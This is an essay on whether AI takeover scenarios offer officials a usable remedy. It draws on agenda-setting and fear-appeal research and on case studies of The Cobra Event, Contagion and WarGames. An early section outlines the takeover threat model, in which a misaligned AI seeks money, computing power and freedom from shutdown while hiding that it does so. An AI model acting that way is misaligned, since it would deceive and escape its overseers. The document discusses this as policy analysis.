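# Whether AI takeover scenarios give officials an actionable remedy

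## What would count as a remedy an official can use?

### AI takeover and the stories about it

An AI takeover is an event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain lasting power over human affairs against the wishes of the people affected. None has happened. The idea has appeared in novels and films for about a century, and philosophers and computer scientists have debated it seriously for some decades. Some of the people who build today's most capable systems think it is a real danger, while others in the field think it is far-fetched.

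These systems are mostly large neural networks, programs made up of billions of adjustable numbers. Companies train them rather than write them line by line. An automatic procedure feeds the network text, images and exercises, and gradually changes the numbers until the outputs score well. A company that trains the most capable models of its time is called a frontier developer. Its engineers can measure what a finished model does, but can only partly work out from the numbers why it does it.

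Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. It is a problem because training rewards behaviour, and the same behaviour can come from different aims. Suppose one model gives honest answers because it has learned to aim at honesty, and another because testers reward answers that look honest. The two will score the same until a case comes up where a false answer would look better than a true one.

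Superintelligence usually means an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. People who fear a takeover tend to argue that a system with almost any long-range aim will achieve it better with more money, more computing power and no one able to switch it off, so a system whose aims differ from ours has a reason to seek those things and to hide that it is doing so. If it is also much better than we are at planning, persuasion and breaking into computers, they argue, we may notice too late or fail to stop it. Critics dispute every step. They argue that trained systems may have no real long-range aims, that alignment may turn out to be ordinary engineering, and that factories, armies and laws may slow down even a very clever adversary. The question here does not depend on who is right, only on the danger being serious enough for people to warn officials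 about it.

Many of the warnings are takeover scenarios, which are step-by-step accounts of how an AI takeover could happen, told as fiction or as a forecast. *AI 2027*, a 2025 narrative forecast with dated events, is a well-known example. The remedy sought is usually a pause (a deliberate halt or slowdown in training more capable AI models), a treaty, or more alignment research. A health secretary or the head of an export-control bureau probably could not deliver any of these alone. Older security fiction sometimes dealt with threats that had a more obvious remedy. For *The Cobra Event*, a 1997 thriller about an engineered virus, the obvious response was to buy vaccine.

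### Why a warning may need a remedy attached

Governments receive many more warnings than they act on. The best-known account of which warnings get attention is John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of how the US federal government takes up some issues and not others.

In 1972 Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen compared organisations to garbage cans, in which problems, solutions, participants and occasions for choosing move around more or less independently of one another. Kingdon started from this picture, and in the extracts on the University of Utah's *Garbage Can* page he points out that solutions therefore often come first. People work on a solution because they have some interest in it, such as keeping a job or enlarging their unit, and then look for a problem it might solve.

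From this he developed the idea of three streams that run through a political system at the same time. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes the problem stream as the recognition that policymakers need to address something, often because a major event has drawn public attention to a problem that people think policymakers can solve. The question of a remedy therefore arises even in the part of the theory that is nominally about problems. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, and Brookings describes the strongest as well thought out, technically viable and easy to implement. The politics stream consists of swings in the national mood, shifts in the balance of organised forces and events inside government.

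Occasionally the streams meet, and for a short time a change that had seemed impossible becomes possible. Someone usually has to join them, and writers in this tradition call that person a policy entrepreneur. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2017) puts the entrepreneur at the center of its account. According to a guide from the Commons Library, a resource for campaigners, research that only defines a problem is less likely to succeed than problem definition combined with advocacy for a proposal that fits it. The chances rise substantially when problem, proposal and politics are all combined.

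Where do the proposals come from? Kingdon's image is a "primeval soup" of ideas among researchers, congressional staff, budget officials and lobbyists, who try them out on each other over lunch, in papers and at hearings. Most ideas sink. The process of "softening up" an audience for the ones that last often takes years. A training resource from Cochrane, the health-evidence network, lists what the survivors have in common:

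- they are technically feasible;
- they fit the dominant values and the current national mood;
- they look acceptable in view of the constraints people expect later, such as the budget and the likely political support or opposition.

In *Technical Feasibility*, Hudson says the first criterion is whether people could carry out the proposal with resources that exist or that they could easily create. He adds, admitting to a moment's cynicism, that effectiveness is not necessarily high on the list. A proposal can be feasible, popular and affordable but do very little about the danger that prompted it.

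If Kingdon is right, the effect of a frightening story depends partly on which proposals already exist. A novel or forecast can draw attention to a danger within a week, but specialists take years to make a proposal workable. A newly alarmed official will use whatever proposal is already available, and if none is suitable, attention will probably move elsewhere before anyone has drafted one.

Kingdon's scheme is loose, so it is easy to fit to a case after the event. Cairney says its flexible concepts suit almost any context, which he considers a weakness as well as an attraction, and he thinks most scholars apply it superficially. The scheme also described only one government in one period. I would trust it as a guide to what to look for in a case, but much less to predict which warning will succeed.

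The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the remedy part of the definition of a problem. In *Policy Analysis Is What Information Systems Are Not*, a chapter reissued after his death, Wildavsky (2018) writes that whether a difficulty is a problem "depends on what I can do about it". He calls his inability to go to Mars only a longing. In policy analysis, he argues, a problem can't exist apart from a proposed solution, and the solution has to belong to an organisation with incentives to act.

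Wildavsky is defining the analyst's job, which is to find problems that specific organisations can solve. Taken literally, his slogan sounds perverse, since an asteroid on course for the Earth would be a problem even if nobody could deflect it. His test is also easier to meet than the slogan implies. He says his inability to explain how the tides influence the stock market would become a problem for him as soon as he had a hypothesis about how he might influence the factors that link them. By that standard an AI takeover already counts as a problem, because people have plenty of hypotheses about how to prevent one, though they often lack an organisation that could act on them.

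Deborah Stone's *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (Political Science Quarterly, 1989) examines an earlier step, in which a bad condition becomes a public problem. Stone argues that people put up with the condition while they see it as accident or fate, and that it becomes a public problem when they come to believe that people caused it and could change it. Political actors therefore compete to tell the story of the cause. *Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook chapter from Maricopa Community Colleges, sorts Stone's stories into four kinds. In an accidental story, such as a hurricane, nobody is at fault. In an intentional story, someone knowingly did harm, such as a cigarette maker that kept selling after seeing the evidence of harm. A mechanical story involves things without a will of their own that people designed, programmed or trained to produce certain consequences,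 or people who carry out others' orders automatically. In an inadvertent story, a well-meant policy has a bad side effect.

Different stories about what caused a harm tend to lead to different offices. Prosecutors and regulators deal with culprits, safety inspectors with faulty machines, legislators with the bad side effects of rules they wrote, and relief agencies with hurricanes. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Establishing Causality* notes that people use such stories in policy debates to win support for a specific solution.

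AI takeover is hard to classify because it fits all four categories. If the machine simply "wakes up", the story is close to an accident. If the machine is the villain, the culprit is one that no court can summon. An official has something to act on only when the author traces the cause to people, such as a company that skipped a test, or to a rule that let it do so. Two scenarios with the same ending can therefore differ in whether they give an official anything to act on.

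### Fear with and without a way out

Psychologists have run experiments on a closely related question for more than half a century. They call a message that tries to frighten people into following a recommendation a fear appeal. The theory most relevant to remedies is the extended parallel process model, which Kim Witte published in 1992 in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals*.

On Witte's account, a person who receives such a message first judges how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems minor or unlikely, the message has no effect. If it seems serious, the person then appraises efficacy, which consists of response efficacy, the belief that the recommended act would work, and self-efficacy, the belief that one can do it. Threat determines how strongly people respond, and efficacy determines what kind of response they make (Witte 1995, *Generating Effective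 Risk Messages*).

Witte's example is skin cancer. Someone who feels at risk and believes that sunscreen helps will plan to wear it, which Witte calls danger control. Someone who feels at risk but believes it is too late will turn to fear control, trying to get rid of the fear by not thinking about it, playing it down or getting angry at whoever brought it up. People switch from the first to the second at a "critical point", where perceived threat begins to outweigh perceived efficacy. With a moderately good remedy, more fear helps up to that point and does harm beyond it. Witte noted in 1995 that researchers had not yet explored the critical point, so it was a conjecture at the time.

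Two of her cases are useful beyond health advice. After the Chernobyl accident, European authorities tried to reassure people that their own reactors were safe, but people wanted to know about remedies more than the probability of an accident. In a French poll near two nuclear power stations, 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident, 40% wanted to know about measures to protect the public if one happened, and 43% wanted to know how to prevent accidents and what radioactivity does.

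A good remedy is not enough if people do not find the warning frightening. In 1988 two US health authorities announced that 80 million households should test their homes for radon, a radioactive gas that can cause lung cancer. Although the test was simple and cheap and offended no industry, the public did very little, because people did not believe that radon threatened them in particular.

Witte also observes that writers of risk messages often leave out the remedy, and she suspects this explains much of the messages' bad reception. She lists nuclear fallout, radioactive waste and DNA technology among hazards that people dread and feel unable to do anything about. AI takeover presumably belongs in the same group.

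The experiments support only a weaker version of the theory. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the largest collection of them, pooled 127 articles with 248 independent samples and 27,372 people. The University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015) dates the experiments to between 1962 and 2014. The average effect across attitudes, intentions and behaviour was small to moderate, at 0.29 standard deviations (d = 0.29). This means that the average person who saw the frightening message scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group.

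Tannenbaum and colleagues separated two claims that people often confuse. The strong claim is that a frightening message without an efficacy statement backfires, and the weak claim is that it merely works less well. The data supported only the weak claim, and the team found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. Strongly frightening messages that included an efficacy statement had an effect of d = 0.43 over 92 comparisons. The older, strong claim survives in teaching material, where ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)* still states that health messages that don't explain how to reduce a risk can backfire. If the weak claim is right, a takeover scenario that offers no remedy would be less effective but not harmful.

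A later analysis, *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022), covered 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants. It coded separately whether messages assured people that the remedy works and that they could carry it out. Messages that said the remedy works had an effect of d = 0.35, against 0.18 for messages that gave no information on that point. Messages that told people they could carry it out did no better than messages that left this out (0.29 against 0.31). If the result carried over to officials, a warning would be more effective if it claimed that the remedy works, but not if it showed that officials have the power to carry it out.

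This finding may not carry over to officials. The audience can plainly perform most of the acts in these experiments, such as using a condom or getting vaccinated, so telling people that they can may add little. But an official often doesn't know whether the law allows an act or whose budget would pay for it. The evidence on self-efficacy is also thin. Two thirds of the sample contained no information about it, and Bigsby and Albarracín found only one study that had varied the two kinds of efficacy independently.

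The bigger limitation is that the subjects were mostly members of the public, not officials. About half of the samples in the 2022 analysis consisted of people aged 18 to 22, and 80% of the messages were about health. The effect also varied widely by topic. It was 0.55 for cancer but only 0.06 for messages about the environment or society, the topics in the data closest to a danger that no individual can avert alone. The lower figure rests on only eleven comparisons, but it is a reason to doubt that fear works on a collective threat as it does on a personal one.

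People also don't always act on their intentions. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a systematic review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals had favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one study had measured behaviour, and in that study the frightening version of a flipchart made no difference to how many people had a tetanus vaccination. Some researchers think fear appeals work only in very rare cases. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* traces this dispute back to at least 1969.

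Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals worked better when they recommended something people do once rather than something they have to keep doing. A warning may therefore be more likely to get an official to sign a purchase order than to run an inspection regime for twenty years. Nobody has shown that ministers resemble undergraduates in this, and ministers have advisers, lawyers and careers to think of. Still, Karl Weick's essay *Small Wins*, which is about social problems rather than health advice, reports that at high levels of arousal people cope in more primitive ways and fall back on their dominant habits. Holding office probably doesn't fully protect people from that.

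### Five questions, and a sixth

This work makes it plausible that a warning is more effective when it comes with a remedy, but it offers little guidance on what the remedy must be like when the audience is a government. The test below is this reference's own. It draws on Wildavsky's insistence on a specific organisation and Kingdon's criterion of feasibility, but none of the scholars above proposed it, and no experiments have tested it.

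1. Is the act named?
2. Does one identifiable office have the legal power and the money?
3. Does the technique exist?
4. Does it work without the consent of rivals?
5. Can the official tell that it has been done?

A remedy is usable if the answer to all five questions is yes. For example, a health secretary might order a fixed number of doses of a licensed vaccine. The act is a purchase, the department has the authority and the budget, manufacturers know how to make the product, no foreign government has to agree, and a clerk can count the vials. The order passes the test even if those doses would not stop the next outbreak.

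The first question is meant to exclude aims that look like acts. An official who accepts the aim "Make AI safe" still doesn't know what to do. "Require a test of every model above a certain size before its release" is an act, although some details remain to be settled.

The second question is about levers, meaning specific powers, budget lines or rules that a named office can use. The test is deliberately narrow and counts only levers that exist when the official reads the scenario. A legislature can create new powers, so a government as a whole could in principle do almost anything, but a new law needs hundreds of people to agree, and a frightened reader in one department can't secure that agreement. A scenario whose remedy is a law not yet passed therefore fails the test, though it may do good in the long run.

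Under the third question, a remedy has to rest on something people already know how to do. Research programmes cause confusion here because an agency head can sign a grant for alignment research today, but the dependable alignment method it is meant to produce does not yet exist. The grant itself passes and can fairly be counted as usable, as long as nobody treats it as the method.

In the fourth question, "rivals" means other states, competing companies and anyone else who gains by not cooperating. A treaty fails on this question because it requires other parties' consent. A pause that one country imposes on its own companies is harder to classify. The government can order it without asking anyone, but if foreign developers carry on, the pause loses much of its intended effect. The sensible reading is that a remedy fails when a rival's refusal would defeat its purpose, even if the order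 is lawful and easy to give.

The fifth question is whether an official can tell that the remedy has been completed. An official can count vials or read a signed licence refusal, but has nothing comparable to look at when a company says it trains its models responsibly. If the remedy is an agreement about AI development, the question becomes one of verification, meaning ways for one party to check that another is keeping the agreement. Completion is a much lower standard than success, but it matters because an official who can't tell whether subordinates or companies have complied can't correct them, or show a successor or an auditor that anything happened.

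The test deliberately leaves out political will. The proposals that survive in Kingdon's account have to suit the national mood, and moods change faster than statutes do. The test covers only the remedy and the office, so a remedy can be usable even in a year when nobody wants to use it. The answers also come in degrees. An office may have the power but only half the money, or a technique may work only in the laboratory. In such cases, identifying the question on which the remedy falls short is more informative than a pass or a fail.

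The sixth question, adequacy, is whether the remedy would reduce the danger once carried out. It stays outside the test because whether a remedy works is separate from whether an official can use it. An agency could order a warning label on every chatbot and confirm within a month that the labels were there, but this would not hinder an AI system trying to gain power. A worldwide, well-policed halt to training might do a great deal to prevent a takeover, but no office can order one. A single score for both could hide this difference by rating the label and the halt about equally.

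Adequacy is also much harder to judge. Officials can assess a vaccine using trials, blood tests and past epidemics. There has never been an AI takeover, so any claim that a measure would prevent one rests on argument, experiments with weaker systems and analogies, and well-informed people disagree about how far to trust each.

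## How did a thriller about a virus lead to a vaccine stockpile?

### From the novel to the money

Richard Preston, the American author of *The Hot Zone*, a non-fiction bestseller about the Ebola virus, published the novel *The Cobra Event* on 21 October 1997. In it, a deranged scientist builds a virus and tests it on New York. According to MIT Technology Review's *Science-Fiction Policy* (1998), the virus combines smallpox, the common cold, a fast-multiplying insect virus, and a genetic defect that makes people mutilate themselves. Victims seem to have a cold, then start chewing off their lips and fingers. The heroine, a young pathologist at the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), has to find the source.

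President Bill Clinton heard of the book about two months later. At a private gathering in Hilton Head, South Carolina, in late December 1997, he asked Craig Venter, who ran a gene-sequencing institute, whether terrorists could use genetic mapping to alter viruses or to combine smallpox with something deadlier. Venter said they could, and urged him to read Preston's book. Susan Wright, a historian of science and a critic of the spending that resulted, takes this account from Clinton's memoirs in *Terrorists and biological weapons* (2006), the fullest history of what followed.

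The novel frightened Clinton, and he asked officials and members of Congress to read it and tell him what they thought. John Hamre, the Pentagon's second most senior official, replied that the scenario was "theoretically plausible".

Meanwhile Richard Clarke, who handled counterterrorism at the National Security Council, was trying to raise money for defence against germ weapons, a threat he thought most departments weren't taking seriously. His boss, the national security adviser Sandy Berger, told him to scare the cabinet. So in March 1998 Clarke brought some forty senior officials to a secret exercise about an outbreak in California and the Southwest. William Haseltine, a genetic engineer with a biotechnology company, had designed the imaginary virus. Its symptoms looked like smallpox, so the government would vaccinate everyone against smallpox, but it killed by causing a haemorrhagic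 fever with no cure. Clarke demanded that each department head explain what their department would do, and it soon became clear that the government had little idea how it would respond. According to Wright, the exercise did not address whether anyone could make such a virus.

A few weeks later, on 10 April, Clinton led a discussion with seven outside experts. The White House's *Roundtable on Genetic Engineering and Biological Weapons* (1998), the press notice for the day, also lists the secretaries of defense and health, the attorney general and the director of the CIA. Clarke had picked the experts with help from three of the seven, so their broad agreement is not surprising. Clinton asked whether fears like those Preston described were plausible, and the experts assured him that they were. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate in biology, argued that germ weapons could outpace the country's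 defences. Jerome Hauer, who ran emergency management for New York City, said the city wasn't ready. Thomas Monath said the government lacked the vaccines it needed. He was a vice president of OraVax, a vaccine company in financial trouble that was seeking a Pentagon subcontract to make smallpox vaccine. Venter, whose business was gene sequencing, pushed for federal money for it. Only Barbara Rosenberg, of the Federation of American Scientists, pressed for something the government couldn't buy. She wanted the United States to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, which had no inspection system.

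The president's press secretary told reporters that the session was not meant to be a decision-making meeting (Federation of American Scientists, 1998), but decisions soon followed. Frank Young, a former head of emergency preparedness at the Public Health Service and one of the seven experts, wrote up the group's advice. He had in mind about $100 million a year, but Lederberg insisted on at least five times as much. The experts asked for almost $2 billion over five years, including $420 million for a national stockpile of antibiotics and vaccines. They claimed that the stockpile would cut death and illness by a factor of 10 to 100.

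On 22 May Clinton announced at the Naval Academy in Annapolis that the government would stockpile medicines and vaccines for civilians. In June he asked Congress to add about $300 million to the 1999 budget for defence against biological and chemical terrorism, including $51 million for the stockpile. Congress approved most of the request, including the full $51 million. TIME dates Clinton's signature to 21 October 1998, a year to the day after the novel came out. The $51 million went to the CDC and was about an eighth of what the experts had wanted for the stockpile over five years. The stockpile's first task was to prepare for the millennium computer bug, in case it disrupted medical supplies. It still exists as the Strategic National Stockpile.

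### What was under way without the novel

Told like that, the story makes Preston look like the cause, but most of the pieces were in place before Clinton opened the book.

In March 1995 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway and killed 12 people. It had also tried and failed to use anthrax. That same year the Iraqi government disclosed a large former biological weapons programme after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the country's weapons work, defected. A presidential directive, PDD-39, had already made the Public Health Service responsible for medical help after a chemical or biological attack, and Young asked the Senate for more money for this work. In 1996 Congress authorised $42.6 million for training, medical response teams and exercises.

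Proposals for far more spending were also piling up. In 1996 Lederberg and a colleague argued in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that germ attacks could cause casualties on the scale of nuclear weapons, but that medicine could greatly reduce the harm, as it could not after a nuclear attack. In October 1997 a Pentagon advisory panel that included Lederberg recommended an extra $1 billion for chemical and biological defence. On 1 January 1998 an Institute of Medicine committee called for hospital stockpiles of antidotes. In March Donald Henderson, who had led the campaign to eradicate smallpox, said the country needed another 20 million doses of smallpox vaccine. The White House science office had already noted, in an earlier report on infectious disease, that drugs and vaccines might run short in an epidemic.

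Television added to the fear. In November 1997 Defense Secretary William Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on a news programme and claimed that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. Wright calls this a wild overestimate. In February 1998 Ken Alibek, who had helped run the Soviet germ weapons programme before defecting in 1992, told an interviewer that the programme's weapons could have killed everyone on Earth several times over. On the eve of the Annapolis speech, the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Plans Vaccine Stockpile Against Germ Terrorism* (1998) reported that Attorney General Janet Reno had told the Senate in April that she didn't think the country had a significant stockpile.

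In a January 1999 interview with two New York Times reporters, Clinton explained how he became interested in the subject (American Presidency Project, *Interview With Judith Miller and William J. Broad*, 1999). He began with the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, the Tokyo attack, Oklahoma City and the fate of Soviet weapons scientists. He mentioned the novel only after these, and said Preston's sources had seemed fairly credible. Berger had been teasing him that day for having raised the subject six years earlier, when nobody around him had thought about it. Steven Simon, one of Clarke's aides, told Wright he thought the president had made up his mind before the April meeting.

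The novel was not entirely an outside influence on the government, because people with government ties had helped Preston with it. Richard Danzig, a former Pentagon official who had long warned about germ weapons, opened doors in the government for him and offered literary suggestions. Bill Patrick, a veteran of the old American germ weapons programme, advised him, and so did Frank Young. Young was also the moderator when Clinton asked experts whether the novel was plausible. A photograph caption in the National Library of Medicine's *White House Roundtable on Biological Warfare Preparation* (1998) names him in that role.

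Preston probably still deserves some credit for the timing. According to TIME, the terrorism scholar Martha Crenshaw treats the April meeting as a result of Clinton's reading, and cites a Washington Post report from May 1998 in which some officials were surprised at how fast the White House had moved. But Clarke was running his own campaign in the same months, so the speed doesn't settle whether the novel was responsible. The novel also gave officials a story to cite. In February 1999 Donna Shalala, the health secretary, opened an article about preparing for bioterrorism with *The Cobra Event* and offered the stockpile as one answer.

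But the stockpile proposal came from experts, not from the thriller's plot. Existing vaccines would have been of little use against Preston's virus, an invented hybrid that nobody had a vaccine for, and even less use against Haseltine's, which he had designed so that vaccination would fail. Although the alarm was about engineered viruses, most of the money went to protection against germs that doctors already understood. This is much what Kingdon would predict, since the experts had the proposal ready and the president's alarm gave them a chance to attach it to his concern.

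### "Science-fiction policy"

In November 1998, MIT Technology Review objected that the government was preparing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars in an exaggerated response to a work of fiction. C. J. Peters, a leading CDC expert on dangerous viruses, said there was "no way in hell" Preston's virus would work. Norton Zinder, a molecular biologist, also thought it had no chance, and accused popularisers and Pentagon experts seeking funding of making a living out of scaring people. The magazine noted that tuberculosis killed 3 million people in 1997, while Ebola killed about 25 people a year, and argued that the money should go to better vaccines for common diseases. Two years after the novel reached the White House, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Bad Medicine for Biological Terror* again traced the administration's priority for biological defence to the president's reading.

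Peters and Zinder were probably right about the virus, but that weakens the case for the policy less than it seems to. Antibiotics are just as useful against anthrax whether or not the Cobra virus could exist, and the magazine itself accepted that smallpox and anthrax were legitimate concerns.

A more serious objection came from people who study terrorists. In September 1997 the General Accounting Office, the investigative arm of Congress, reported that intelligence agencies still thought terrorists preferred bombs, because germs are harder to turn into weapons and their results are unpredictable. Paul Pillar, deputy head of the CIA's counterterrorism centre, believed that the focus on exotic weapons took money from general counterterrorism measures that could save more lives. In August 1998 al-Qaeda attacked two American embassies with ordinary explosives, killing 224 people. None of these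 critics doubted that a government could buy medicine, but they questioned whether that was an adequate response and what else the money could have done.

Critics of the budget request also had a reason to make the novel sound important. They said the president had gotten the idea from a thriller, which made the request look embarrassing.

### Smallpox vaccine up to 2002

For smallpox, the government had to have a vaccine made. According to the National Academies' *Policy Context of Smallpox Preparedness*, the manufacturer Wyeth stopped making the vaccine for general use in 1982, two years after the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated. In April 1999 the administration decided to keep the American samples of the virus so that scientists could develop new vaccines. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Refuses to Destroy Its Rare Smallpox Stocks* adds that the administration was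 seeking $30 million for research on anthrax and smallpox vaccines.

In September 2000 the CDC agreed to pay OraVax, Monath's company, $343 million over twenty years for a new smallpox vaccine, starting with 40 million doses. Wright notes that every expert at the April 1998 meeting except Rosenberg eventually benefited from biodefence contracts as a member of or adviser to a biotechnology firm. This is a reason to give their agreement less weight, though it doesn't make their advice wrong.

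After the September 2001 attacks and the anthrax letters that followed, which killed five people, spending grew and the novel no longer mattered much. In November 2001 the health department ordered 155 million more doses for $428 million from Acambis, which by then owned OraVax. Congress added support for smallpox vaccine development in a bioterrorism act that President George W. Bush signed in June 2002.

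Using the vaccine was much harder than ordering it. The vaccine has dangerous side effects, and nobody could say how likely an attack was. The chairman of the government's vaccine advisory committee suggested vaccinating up to 20,000 members of special response teams. That autumn, health officials described a plan that began with up to 500,000 people, and Bush announced the final policy on 13 December 2002. To carry it out, the CDC had to ask the states, territories and largest cities for their own plans, and health workers then had to agree to be vaccinated.

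### *Contagion* and the British orders

On 3 February 2021 Matt Hancock, then the British health secretary, told the radio station LBC that *Contagion*, Steven Soderbergh's 2011 thriller about a pandemic, had influenced his vaccine policy. *Matt Hancock tells LBC how film Contagion alerted him* (Grafton-Green, 2021) reports that he took two lessons from the film. The first was that demand for a working vaccine would be huge, so he insisted on ordering enough for every adult to have two doses. The second was that the worst moment would come after the vaccine arrived, when people fought over who should get it first, so he asked for clinical advice on priorities very early and published the order of priority in August or September 2020. He added that he wouldn't call the film his primary source of advice.

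According to the trade magazine *The Medicine Maker*, Britain signed for 100 million doses of the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine in June 2020 and announced a deal for 30 million Pfizer doses the next month. ITV's *Covid* (2021) reports that Hancock had overruled advisers who wanted only 30 million Oxford doses. At two doses each, 30 million doses would have covered 15 million people, while 100 million would cover 50 million, close to the whole adult population.

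The evidence that the film influenced the vaccine policy comes almost entirely from Hancock himself. The only other source is an anonymous adviser who, according to Vice, told Sky News that the health secretary "kept referring to the end of the film". The adviser's account has some value because it describes what Hancock said in private while the policy was taking shape, but an unnamed adviser to a minister is not a neutral source.

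Stephen Bush (2021), in *Contagion helped Matt Hancock out of trouble*, gives a reason to be careful with Hancock's story about the film. For most of 2020, Hancock was one of a handful of ministers who consistently argued that science would deliver a vaccine, while some colleagues found him absurdly optimistic. By February 2021 he was plainly right, but saying so would have drawn attention to how wrong his colleagues, including the prime minister, had been. Bush argues that the folksy film story was the one answer Hancock could safely give, though he doesn't call it untrue.

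Others also have a claim to the success. Katy Balls, a political journalist at the Spectator, reports that the first draft of the AstraZeneca contract did not secure Britain's supply. Hancock passed it to Downing Street, where the chief scientific adviser, Sir Patrick Vallance, and the prime minister's aides spotted the problem. Kate Bingham, who led the government's Vaccine Taskforce, says in her witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that the prime minister set the taskforce's objectives, the first of which was to secure vaccines for the UK. The Inquiry's *Module 4 Chair's Statement* credits existing research networks, the taskforce, a willingness to fund vaccines before anyone knew they would work, and a flexible regulator.

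If the film mattered, it probably affected the size of an order that Britain would have placed anyway, and perhaps how early it published the vaccine queue. That could still be a large effect, because the bigger order covered 35 million more people.

### Who could sign for what

The five questions from the previous section apply to the purchases, and also to the remedy that Rosenberg proposed and to Hancock's priority list.

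| Remedy | Is the act named? | Which office has the power and the money? | Does the technique exist? | Does it work without rivals' consent? | Can officials tell it is done? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US civilian stockpile, 1998 | Yes, buy antibiotics and vaccines | The CDC, once Congress had voted the money | Yes for known germs, no for engineered ones | Yes | Yes, by counting |
| Treaty inspections, 1998 | Only in outline | No single office | In part | No | Only as far as inspectors can see |
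| 100 million Oxford doses, 2020 | Yes | Ministers, with Downing Street and the Treasury | Not yet proven | Yes, with a factory in Britain | Yes, by counting |
| British priority list, 2020 | Yes | The health secretary, on clinical advice | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The stockpile is not quite as clear an example of an actionable remedy as its reputation suggests, because no office had money for it when Clinton finished the novel. The president could issue a directive and ask Congress for funds, the health secretary could defend the request, and the CDC could buy only after Clinton signed the appropriation in October. The remedy was practical because Congress votes on a budget every year, so a $51 million item could be included in a bill that was going to pass in some form. A remedy that needs a routine appropriation is slower than one that needs only a signature, but it is much easier to achieve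 than a new regulatory law.

The treaty is a good comparison because it was on the same agenda. Clinton had called for inspections in his State of the Union address that January, and the White House notice listed them as a subject for the April meeting. Inspections arguably addressed the larger danger, states with real weapons programmes. But an inspection regime needs the agreement of the countries to be inspected, and according to Wright the United States itself weakened the proposals over the next two years. Officials could start on the stockpile without that agreement, as soon as the April meeting ended.

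Hancock's order had a different weak point. In June 2020 no regulator had approved any Covid vaccine, so strictly the technique didn't exist. Britain got round this by paying for doses at its own risk. An office can do that on an ordinary contract as long as someone accepts that the money may be lost. British officials also feared that the United States, a rival buyer, would ban vaccine exports, so they paid almost all the manufacturing costs in return for secure supply from a British plant. The contract passed the fourth question only because Vallance and the Downing Street aides had rewritten it with that question in mind.

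### The thriller Clinton forgot

Just after praising *The Cobra Event* in the 1999 interview, Clinton mentioned another novel, in which terrorists shut down telephone networks in the Northeast and the Midwest. When the reporters asked for the title, he couldn't remember it and said he read so many things.

That second book makes Preston's influence harder to judge. In the same week of May 1998, Clinton issued directives on terrorism and on protecting computer and communications networks, so the forgotten telephone thriller also preceded a policy on its subject. Nobody credits the book with that policy, and Clinton attributed his concern about computers to the vice president, an incident involving Defense Department machines and his reading about hackers. Perhaps the telephone thriller had as much effect as Preston's novel and lacked only a memorable title, or perhaps neither had much effect.

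Both cases are well known because a purchase followed. A president who reads thrillers for pleasure reads dozens, most of them about some threat, and no one records the ones he did nothing about. Hancock was presumably not the only minister who had seen *Contagion*. In early 2021, Israel, the Seychelles and the United Arab Emirates had all given more vaccine doses per person than Britain, and no film got the credit. There is no way to estimate even a rough success rate without counting the stories that led to no action.

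The two cases show that a story can reach a person with power, who can then, within months, back a remedy that specialists have prepared. They are weaker evidence that having a remedy ready is what made officials act, because any story that led to a purchase must have involved a remedy someone could buy. Testing that would require a list of what officials read and watched before they acted and before they failed to act, noting which stories had a ready remedy. The telephone thriller would belong on the list, but its title has not been identified.

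## Did films about hacking, missiles and nuclear war also come with a fix?

Ronald Reagan's film-watching is unusually well documented. From their first weekend at Camp David, the presidential retreat in Maryland, he and his wife invited a few staff members to watch films with them on Friday and Saturday nights. Reagan kept a diary, and one of the guests, the assistant press secretary Mark Weinberg, later published a memoir of the film nights. In 1983 Reagan watched two films at Camp David in which a nuclear war starts or nearly starts. He signed a directive on computer security fifteen months after the first and a treaty four years after the second. Historians still disagree about what led him to sign the treaty.

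### *WarGames* and the open port

In *WarGames*, a teenager who thinks he has found a computer game breaks into the computer of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for missile attacks, and nearly starts a third world war. The film opened on 3 June 1983, and Reagan saw it the next night. Kaplan (2016), in *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, uses interviews and documents in the Reagan Library to reconstruct what happened next. The following Wednesday, Reagan met his national security advisers and sixteen members of Congress to discuss arms talks with the Soviet Union. He described the film's plot in detail and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like this could really happen. A week later, Vessey told him that the problem was much worse than he thought.

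Vessey could answer so quickly because his staff passed the question to Donald Latham, an assistant secretary of defense who had worked at the National Security Agency (NSA), the U.S. code-breaking and eavesdropping service. Latham knew that the NSA had long been hacking into Soviet and Chinese communications, and he concluded that those countries could someday do the same to the United States. He was also an old friend of Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation. In a 1967 paper, Ware had warned that once many people could reach a computer from unprotected places, anyone with certain skills could get in and move around freely.

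Ware also helped with the film. When the screenwriters, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, asked him whether a boy could dial into NORAD, he told them that some officers liked to work from home at weekends and left a port open. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity*, Lasker recalls that he had known the Reagans since they came to his parents' dinner parties in his childhood, and that he arranged the Camp David screening through Nancy Reagan. Like *The Cobra Event*, the film reached the president with help from people who already worked on the danger it portrayed.

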